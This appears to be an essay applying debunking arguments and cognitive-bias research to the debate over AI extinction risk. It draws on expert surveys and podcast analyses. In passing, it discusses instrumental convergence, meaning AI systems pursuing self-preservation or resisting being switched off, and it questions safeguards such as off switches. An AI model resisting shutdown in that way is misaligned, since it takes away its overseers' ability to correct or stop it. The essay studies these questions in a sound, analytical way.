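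Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong, without checking his reasoning, and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, got the idea at the age of five from an argument between his parents. His father said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which is true no matter who says it, and his mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

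Bulverism is one form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because of later experiments. Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* describes the fallacy as confusing how someone discovers an idea with how they justify it.

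Marcus complains that the argument for extinction is missing a step. Readers can check whether anyone has supplied that step, as they could check Lewis's arithmetic, and whether Marcus dislikes the AI industry has no bearing on the answer. Lewis also noticed that both sides of a debate can use Bulverism equally well. One side can say that doomers want to feel important, and the other that sceptics want to sleep at night, but a reader learns nothing about AI from either claim.

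### When an origin does matter

Yet some origins are a good reason to doubt a belief. Someone who decides whether AI will cause extinction by tossing a coin has an unjustified belief, whichever way the coin lands. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of a debunking argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
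2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A critic can test the second premise by asking whether the process would have produced the same belief if the facts had been different. Kahane's example is a doting mother who would admire her son just as much whatever he did, so a stranger can learn nothing about his conduct from her admiration.

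The first premise requires more than showing that a belief has some cause irrelevant to its truth, since every belief does. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this does not discredit relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no role for any process that does track the truth. It also has to explain why the person still holds the belief. Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, he may later have found good reasons for the ideas and kept believing them because of those reasons.

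A critic who blames robot films for a researcher's fear of AI therefore has to show that she would be just as afraid if the technical arguments were bad. If the films only got her interested in the subject at fourteen, they don't discredit her view, just as Einstein's lack of musical talent doesn't discredit his physics. One sign is whether her view responds to evidence the films leave out. If she became less worried when a safety technique worked better than she had expected, something besides the films is influencing her. The same test applies to a sceptic accused of being unable to imagine anything new. If he takes every failure of an AI system as proof that the technology is too weak to be dangerous, and every success as proof that engineers have it under control, he would probably be just as calm if the danger were real.

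Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone isn't justified in believing a claim. As Kahane stresses, it does not show that the claim is false or justify anyone in believing the opposite. There may also be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute.

These arguments are strongest when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. In the AI debate this happens more often with numbers than with arguments. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power, but it is much harder to examine why he gave the step to permanent disempowerment 40% rather than 25%. If he turned out to have chosen that number while in a gloomy mood, readers should trust it less, but they would have no new reason to reject the argument.

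Most real cases are less clear than a coin toss. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to hold his view because he had gone to Oxford. An AI researcher could have the same experience if she trained in a group where everyone worries about extinction, then met equally able people from elsewhere who had read the same papers and weren't worried.

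Philosophers disagree about how much this should bother her. Ronald Dworkin thought that people can count it as luck if their upbringing inclined them towards a view that their evidence supports. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes, as long as it was about them and not the subject. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, although she has learned nothing about Maine. Vavova concludes that an irrelevant influence is sometimes evidence of error, and undermines a belief when it is. Roger White thinks that Cohen should be troubled because other intelligent people disagree with him, and that the influence itself adds nothing. On either view, the researcher has a good reason to find out why the other group isn't worried.

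### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

The origin of a belief matters more when listeners can't check the argument and have to take someone's word for it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when listeners may discount such testimony as biased. Ballantyne rejects "dogmatic dismissal", in which people assume they are right and conclude that clever, well-informed opponents must be wrong because of bias. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including those who know far more than they do.

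A better reason for discounting someone's opinion doesn't depend on the question in dispute. Ballantyne borrows an example from David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man next to you says the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming you were right about the music, because parents are generally poor judges of their own children's performances. But Ballantyne adds that you should think again if the father is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism. So anyone who accuses a speaker of bias should look for things that might offset it.

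A listener can work out how far to discount someone with a **likelihood ratio**, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a commentator who makes a living from warnings about AI would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. The listener converts her credence into odds and multiplies them by this ratio. If she starts at 10%, her odds are 1 to 9, and the warning raises them to 1.2 to 9, which is a credence of 11.8%. If his warnings came from what Kahane calls an off-track process, he would be equally likely to warn her whether or not the danger were real, so the ratio would be 1 and her credence would stay at 10%.

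The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the same sum works for different speakers.

| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Ratio | Her credence of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from the commentator | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| No warning from the commentator | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| Reassurance from an investor in AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 9.0% |
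| No reassurance from that investor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 18.2% |
| A warning from someone who rarely raises false alarms | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57.1% |

When the investor calls AI safe, her listeners should become a little less confident that it is dangerous, because she is still slightly more likely to say so if it is safe. Some of them instead conclude that it must be dangerous. Her bias weakens her testimony, but her reassurance would be evidence of danger only if she were more likely to offer it when AI is dangerous than when it is safe, as someone with something to hide might be. A critic who thinks she is needs to argue for it. Her silence would be more informative than her reassurance, because it is unusual for her.

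Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and a listener who dislikes a speaker can easily choose numbers that make the ratio equal 1. But to use the method, she has to estimate how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing in each case, and people who accuse others of bias often consider only one case.

If Marcus is right that warnings attract investors, AI companies might well issue them even if there were no danger, and the ratio would be close to 1. But the companies also profit from reassurance, since they want customers to trust their products and governments to leave them alone, and few businesses advertise their products as deadly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that guests from industry on the Lex Fridman podcast were less likely than others to draw pessimistic conclusions about AI. So people who work in the industry seem to be reassuring about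 AI more often than fearful. This doesn't refute Marcus, who was talking about a few leading companies. Optimists may also be more willing to take jobs in the industry.

The same discount applies to investors' claims, but only to unsupported ones. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued on the podcast that claims of existential risk produce no testable hypotheses. He also said they are contradictory because they involve an AI system capable of destroying the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. Anyone can examine both points, and neither is weaker because Andreessen makes money from AI. He also called such claims religious speculation, but that label adds nothing to his point about testing.

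People who give something up to speak out, as Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, tend to get more credit, and they often deserve it. Suppose that one researcher in ten would resign and speak out if the danger were real, and one in fifty if it were not. Such resignations would be uncommon in either case, but five times as likely if the danger were real. Still, the sacrifice is mainly evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose instead that only convinced researchers ever resign, and that half of all researchers would be convinced if the danger were real and a quarter if it were not. If convinced researchers are equally likely to resign in both cases, a resignation is only twice as likely if the danger is real, however much the person gives up.

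Listeners should also count the people who don't resign. If the leading companies employed 5,000 researchers, and each year one in a thousand would leave with a public warning even if AI were perfectly safe, there would be about five such resignations a year. The chance of at least one would be over 99%, so news that somebody had resigned would be almost worthless as evidence. Listeners would need to know whether more people were resigning than one would expect if AI were safe.

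Reassurance can also be more credible when the person giving it has something to lose. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small may lose her funding and some of her friends if she says so. Her reassurance should therefore count for more than an investor's.

Weak testimony can add up if the speakers are independent. Ten such commentators with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 6.2, enough to move a listener from 10% to 41%. But ten colleagues with the same reading list, like forecasters who copy the same published figure, may provide little more evidence than one.

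### Who becomes an expert

Agreement among experts can mislead because experts have interests like anyone else, and also because they chose their field. Kahane describes an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Philosophers widely regard Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that could give people any experiences they liked, as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates don't find it convincing, but few of them become professional philosophers. Philosophers may therefore agree partly because people who disagreed were less likely to stay in the subject.

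Concern among AI safety researchers could reflect who enters the field. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to spend their careers on the problem, while people who find the idea silly work on something else. A survey of safety researchers would then find a high level of concern even if their research had never changed anyone's mind.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations and governments took no further precautions. (A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.) Someone who thinks most of these risks are hype has less reason to spend time on the study's three rounds of questions, so the number of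 experts who agreed is weaker evidence than it looks, though their figures may still be about right.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out whether experts' concern depends on how much they know about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Respondents rated how well they knew several technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was **instrumental convergence**, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their main goals are. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.)

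The better people knew this idea, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some differences on particular points were larger. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew about it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

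Field favors the reading that knowledge raises concern. An engineer who has never heard the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off will naturally assume that the off switch will work, and hearing the argument might change her mind. If so, some sceptics are calm because they haven't heard the best arguments for worrying. The other reading is that concerned people seek out the knowledge. Someone who already worries about AI reads about AI safety and picks up its vocabulary, just as a nervous flier may know a lot about plane crashes. In that case, the correlation is not evidence that the arguments are good.

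In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Afterwards people's views had moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough that it could have been chance, and the passages had similar effects. This is some evidence against the first reading, because new information made little difference. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 for each passage. Years of study might have a larger effect.

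The correlation may also reflect one small group more than experts in general. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the respondents, and most of them came from a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the vocabulary much better than the others. They also agreed less than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people who differ so much from everyone else on both measures could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. Field also acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the email.

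A critic can use ignorance to explain away concern as well as calm. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. In the whole sample, 51% thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", so people can evidently consider the idea without knowing the term.

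Researchers could separate the two readings by asking people how worried they are before they study AI safety and then following them for several years. A stronger test would be to admit applicants to a long course by lottery and compare those who got in with those who didn't. Without such evidence, nobody can justify saying that sceptics would worry if they understood the subject, or that only worriers study it.

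### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons optimists and pessimists give for their views, rather than why they hold them. The study covers nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many leading builders and critics of AI have appeared. Two AI models independently split guests' statements about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. This gave 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk.

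The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 82% of the pairs, nobody could consistently hold both. For these pairs, the models identified the premises that clashed, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if it did not depend on another clash. Of the root disagreements, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current or past facts, and 11.1% about values. Claims about current or past facts made up a larger share, 38.6%, of all the premises in these arguments. So the two sides mostly accept the same facts and want the same outcome, but disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do.

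The study compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would let engineers add safeguards along the way. He also thinks that people could use good AI systems against rogue ones, and that they have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, and argues that an existential disaster allows no second chance. A reader can examine each of these claims without knowing either man's temperament.

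Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later classification of the disagreements. Each conclusion also appears in many pairs. After allowing for this heavy overlap, the researchers estimated that causal disagreements exceeded what the mix of premises would predict by between 6 and 17 percentage points. The arguments came from podcast guests, who may argue differently from the rest of the public.

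Koçak and colleagues also warn that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. A frightened guest, or one who owned many shares, would still offer arguments. The study therefore can't show that psychology plays no part in these views, but it does show that critics have plenty to examine besides psychology.

The guests rarely used the other side's psychology as an argument. The study's appendix sorts the arguments about existential risk by the causal story each relies on. It lists 101 optimistic arguments, counting an argument once for each story it appears under. Only four explain the fear of AI psychologically. Two attribute it to a century of fiction about robot takeovers, one to the anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the smartest people around, and one to an error resembling religious belief. On the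 pessimistic side, 6 of 115 arguments rely on complacency and denial.

Those six arguments are not all Bulverism, because complacency can be part of the danger. If the people who run AI companies can't bear to think about disaster, they may take too few precautions, which makes disaster more likely. A pessimist can use this to predict what will happen without claiming that it refutes any optimist's argument. The status-anxiety argument, by contrast, concludes that talk of existential risk reflects male insecurity rather than an objective assessment, without giving any reason to think the assessment is wrong.

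### The bias blind spot

People who accuse others of bias are likely to overlook the same bias in themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this the **bias blind spot**. They described several common biases to participants, who generally said they were less susceptible than the average American or than their own classmates.

In another of their studies, Stanford students rated themselves on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than the average student there. The researchers then told these students that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked whether their own ratings had been accurate. Only about a quarter admitted to any bias. Most said their ratings were objective, and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of those who denied any bias may have been right, since some students really are above average,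 but they can't all have been right.

Part of the explanation is that people judge whether others are biased by what they do and say, but look for bias in themselves by introspection. People don't notice most of their biases, so introspection tends to find nothing. An AI executive may sincerely report that money has no influence on his view of the risks, and a campaigner may be just as sincere in saying that she doesn't enjoy the attention. Neither report is much use as evidence, because each person would probably say the same thing even if it were false.

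Philosophers who write about bias may have the same trouble. Ballantyne quotes Richard Fumerton, who suspects that some of the colleagues who disagree with him believe what they want to believe, and who thinks he knows himself better than they know themselves. He may be right, but most people would say the same about themselves, so Ballantyne concludes that we can reasonably dismiss opponents as biased much less often than we would like.

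In a 2007 essay, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky warned that people who learn a list of biases may use it only against arguments they already dislike. They can then dismiss any expert they disagree with, calling her overconfident if she is sure, a follower of the crowd if she changes her mind, and a rationalizer if she makes a detailed case. Yudkowsky cited research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with more political knowledge were more prone to accept arguments they liked and find fault with the others, because they knew more that they could use against them.

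Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk is among the highest in the debate, and his warning applies to his admirers as much as to his critics. Readers can check themselves by recalling the last ten articles they read about AI and counting the authors they suspected of bias. If they suspected nine who disagreed with them and none who agreed, it is possible that only those nine were biased, but much more likely that the readers looked for bias only when they disagreed.

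## Biases that raise or lower estimates of danger, and the signs of each

Since the 1970s, psychologists have described some biases that tend to make people worry too much about a danger and others that tend to make them worry too little. Each would show up in arguments about AI, so readers who want to check for bias evenly need to know the signs of both kinds. But some of the best-known experiments have replicated poorly, and several of these biases can either raise or lower an estimate.

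### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club, and experts on risk to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous. Club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the other groups did.

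The experts' ratings closely followed each item's annual death toll, but the other groups' ratings did so only moderately. The psychologists then had people rate the items on nine characteristics, such as whether the risks were voluntary, familiar and controllable. Laypeople tended to rate an item as high-risk if they dreaded it or if it would probably kill them when it went wrong. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. This way of explaining fear by the characteristics of a hazard became known as the **psychometric paradigm**.

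Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year. The official figure is a doubtful standard for judging how exaggerated the public's fear was. In a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky points out that the study asked experts for a best guess first and for upper and lower limits afterwards. People asked in this order tend to anchor on their guess and set the limits too close to it, so some of the gap may have come from overconfident experts.

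Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated one of the original studies almost four decades later and again found that dread and unfamiliarity were the main dimensions. But this pattern is much clearer in group averages than in individuals. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that such characteristics explain only about a fifth of the differences between one person's ratings and another's.

AI fits the profile of a dreaded technology. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. A sign of dread would be an argument that infers how likely a catastrophe is from how horrible or strange it would be. But some of these characteristics are also legitimate evidence. A danger that really is hard to control is more likely to end badly, because people have fewer ways to stop it.

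One way to check whether dread is driving an estimate is to ask the same person about other dreadful events. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 10% chance this century, but extinction by an asteroid less than one in a million, isn't simply turning dread into probability. Asking about probability and priority separately also helps. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman surveyed Americans about 100 public risks and found that they knew fairly well which ones kill the most people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. Their priorities differed from the death tolls mainly because they thought some victims deserved more protection and some problems were more the government's business. Someone who wants more spending on AI safety than on road safety may likewise have different values rather than a mistaken estimate.

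### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this habit the **availability heuristic**. Most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" is easier to recall than "park", but the reverse is true. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that the habit usually works, since common things tend to be easier to recall.

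In the most famous application, *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and warning them about the bias did not help. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. Yudkowsky reports that people's errors correlated with the papers' selective coverage at 0.85 and 0.89.

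This result became a textbook example, but it has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found only two later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths, such as homicides and tornadoes, in all three countries, but only the Americans of 1978 overestimated those deaths. When Pachur combined the three studies, the data were about seven times more probable if people judged dramatic and quiet causes equally well than if they didn't. People's estimates instead followed the deaths they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. The two newer samples were small, with 45 and 85 people, and the analysis covers how people rank causes of death, not how much they worry about them.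 Still, a critic can't assume that frightening headlines produce inflated estimates.

It is unclear whether this raises or lowers estimates of danger from AI. No AI takeover has happened, so people can't check films and headlines against the experiences of people they know. The media might therefore influence estimates of AI risk more than estimates of homicide, but no one has shown that they do. People mostly remember using chatbots for homework and email, which would make AI seem safe.

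Films can also raise or lower estimates of danger. Yudkowsky describes journalists who mention the *Terminator* films as though they were a historical precedent, which he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. But he also suggests that people may have absorbed the lesson that the world gets saved at the end. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger also make serious people dismiss the technical arguments. Real history mostly lowers estimates, because nobody remembers a human extinction. The nearest candidate is the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand survivors, long before writing existed.

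Experts may also be subject to availability bias. Saeri and colleagues had specialists rate the severity of AI risks in their own fields, then asked the whole panel to choose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that some risks outside an expert's field may stand out more, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale left out.

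One way to detect availability bias is to ask people for their estimates again some time after the event that raised them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Afterwards, 29 of them raised their probability of existential risk from AI and 6 lowered it, and the average rose by six percentage points. They may have learned good arguments, or the danger may just have been fresh in their minds. If the researchers asked again after six months and the average had fallen back, even though people still remembered and accepted the arguments, availability would be the better explanation.

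### Feelings that ignore the odds

**Probability neglect** is Sunstein's term for when strong feelings make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) explain this in *Risk as Feelings* by arguing that people react to risks emotionally as well as by calculation, and that their emotions respond more to a vivid image than to a number. A person can picture a plane crash just as clearly whether the odds are one in a thousand or one in ten million.

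Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money, but when each had a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. The low odds seemed to reduce the appeal of the kiss less than that of the cash. In another experiment, students said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, the medians were $1 and $18.

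The kiss result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of the samples. It found a very small effect in the opposite direction for the kiss experiment, according to FORRT's atlas entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. *Many Labs 2* didn't repeat the shock experiment, but *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) gave people choices between lotteries whose outcomes were real shocks. Participants distorted probabilities in much the same way as people in earlier studies of money lotteries. Another group did find that people were less sensitive to probabilities when gambling with unpleasant smells than with money. So people do distort probabilities, but the evidence that strong feelings make the distortion worse is mixed.

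In a debate about AI, the sign of this bias would be a reaction to the danger that stays the same when the probability changes. If a campaigner says that a 10% chance of extinction justifies banning a certain kind of research, one could ask her whether she would still support the ban if the chance were one in a million. If she would, she needs to explain why, and she may be able to, since the loss would be enormous. If she has never considered the question, the number probably played little part in her view.

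Ignoring probability can also make people too calm. Someone who treats everything below 50% as "probably won't happen" will react to a 10% risk of disaster the same way they would to a one-in-a-million risk.

### Cascades and bystanders

Lichtenberg considered an availability cascade as an explanation for the spread of Coxon's warning. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, this chain reaction has two parts. People who know little about a danger treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and people with private doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations. Both make the belief look more widely held than it is, which persuades or silences the next person.

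Kuran and Sunstein supported their theory with case histories, but economists have produced the first part of it in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt told students that an urn held either two A balls and one B ball (urn A) or the reverse (urn B). Each student in turn privately drew a ball, put it back, and publicly guessed which urn it was. If the first two students guess A, a third who draws a B should still guess A, because two draws outweigh one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so later guesses add no information. If the urn is B, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two draws are both A, and then every student who reasons this way will be wrong. Such cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

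Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, treat the availability cascade as another name for the illusory truth effect, which is the tendency to believe statements one has heard repeatedly. The two are related, but a cascade requires many people, whereas the illusory truth effect could occur in one person listening to a recording. A critic who suspects a cascade should therefore look for a large number of people who all cite one another, or who express more certainty in public than in private. Estimates that people reached independently are evidence against a cascade.

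Cascades can spread calm as easily as fear. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why risks that experts consider "relatively minor" sometimes cause great public concern. In their framework, social processes can also weaken the public's response to a risk. The best-known example is the bystander effect. Latané and Darley had people sit in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting participants sat together, someone reported it in 38% of groups. When one participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of participants reported it.

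The usual explanation for why bystanders fail to help is that each person leaves the job to someone else, and that each tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is alarmed, so they all see calm faces. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined over 100 comparisons and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of public fights in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten.

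A person who says "if AI were really that dangerous, governments would have stopped it" may be making the same mistake as the people in the smoky room. Government inaction is some evidence that the danger is low, because governments have advisers and sometimes know things the public doesn't. But it is weak evidence if each government is waiting for another to move first. Telling the difference requires checking whether the people who seem calm have examined the danger or are only watching each other.

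### Optimism and control

In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events, such as owning a home, were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events, such as a heart attack, less likely. Many researchers have since found the same pattern. *Comparing frequency of online news coverage worldwide mortality and perceived risk* reports that people rated the risk to themselves below the risk to society for every cause of death it covered.

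But Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that perfectly accurate people could produce these results. Suppose a disease strikes 5 people in every 100, and everyone knows whether they will get it. In Weinstein's method, people rate their own risk from −3 (much below average) to +3 (much above average). The 95 who will stay healthy might choose −1, because the average risk was already low. The 5 who will fall ill choose +3, because the scale goes no higher. The average is −0.8, so the group looks too optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. Other psychologists have used different methods to defend the claim that the bias exists, and the dispute continues.

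Even if optimism bias is real, it may not apply directly to extinction. Weinstein's students thought they were safer than other people, but extinction would kill everyone, so no one could expect to be safer than average. The bias applies more naturally to AI companies, each of which may think its own models are safer than its rivals'. A survey could test this by asking every company's staff to rank the companies by safety. If each staff put its own company first, most of them would be wrong. If the staff of several companies agreed on which was safest, that would be evidence against the bias.

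People's plans provide stronger evidence of optimism, because anyone can compare a plan with what happened. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would submit their theses, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55 days on average, which was 22 days longer than they had predicted and 7 days longer than their worst case. AI engineers who plan like this will underestimate how long it takes to make a system safe, which can make them too calm about safety work. They may also underestimate how long it takes to build superintelligence, so the same bias can make them too alarmed about the next few years.

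The **illusion of control** is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. In a 1975 paper, Ellen Langer described an office lottery in which some workers chose their own $1 ticket and others received one at random. When a colleague later offered to buy the tickets, workers who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. A 1996 review of 53 experiments supported the general effect, but in 17 newer experiments, Joowon Klusowski and colleagues found little evidence that making a choice is enough to produce it.

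Feeling in control also makes people more willing to take risks. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985) remarks that people accept much higher risks from driving or skiing than from food additives. In an argument about AI, a sign of this bias would be confidence in a safeguard that nobody has tried to defeat, such as an off switch or a sealed test environment. If the safeguard had held up in tests against capable attackers, bias would be a less likely explanation for the confidence. But in 2011 Francesca Gino and colleagues reported that people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. If regulators could stop a dangerous project with one phone call, a person who believes that nobody can stop AI could be underestimating how much control people have.

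### Large numbers and past disasters

William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. This is **scope neglect**, a failure to respond to the size of a problem. The usual explanation is that people imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel.

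Critics of the study noted that it also described the birds as a share of the total population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". People may have reasonably concluded that the numbers were all small. The economist Richard Carson found that in many other surveys people do pay more to solve bigger problems. But they often pay surprisingly little more. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, when the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled.

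Scope neglect affects how much people care about a catastrophe, not how likely they think it is. Someone could correctly estimate the chance of extinction at 5% and still give it no more thought than a 5% chance of a bad recession. Scope neglect can also exaggerate concern, as when a person reacts to the first death caused by a robot as strongly as he would to a million deaths. A sign of this bias is that a person's priorities stay the same when only the number of victims in a scenario changes.

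People also treat the worst disaster they remember as the worst that can happen. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates reported that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers worried about. Ian Burton and colleagues later found that dams and levees could make this worse by preventing small floods. People then feel safe and build more houses, and the rare large flood does so much damage that average yearly losses go up.

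Nobody can exactly replicate these field studies, but insurance records show that recent experience has a similar effect. Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in American communities rise by about 9% after a flood and return to their old level within about nine years. If the risk hasn't changed, people must be either too worried just after the flood or too relaxed before the next one.

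In debates about AI, a sign of this bias would be the claim that because the worst incident so far did only limited damage, the next one will too. That inference is reasonable if something limits the damage. Geologists can rule out a giant earthquake on a short fault because they know how a fault's length affects the energy it can release. Someone who can name a similar limit on the damage AI systems can do isn't showing this bias. Without such a limit, a record of small accidents involving weak systems is little evidence of what strong ones could do.

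### Comfort through familiarity

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if the things are meaningless symbols. A 1989 review of 208 experiments found that this **mere-exposure effect** was robust. Liking something is connected to thinking it safe. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that a technology was more useful than they had thought rated it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment with over 1,500 people and got similar results.

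Yudkowsky describes making the same error. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the greatest benefits, and it caused him "not the least anxiety". After studying the subject in detail, he still expected those benefits but was much more worried about AI. A more powerful technology can be both more useful and more dangerous, so learning that AI can cure diseases shouldn't by itself make anyone feel safer.

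Some AI products may increase this comfort by seeming human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI for financial decisions, found that people who saw the system as more humanlike tended to trust its competence more and therefore saw less risk in using it. It warns that users may feel safer with a system that can still make severe factual errors. But emotional trust, or warmth towards the system, went with slightly higher perceived risk.

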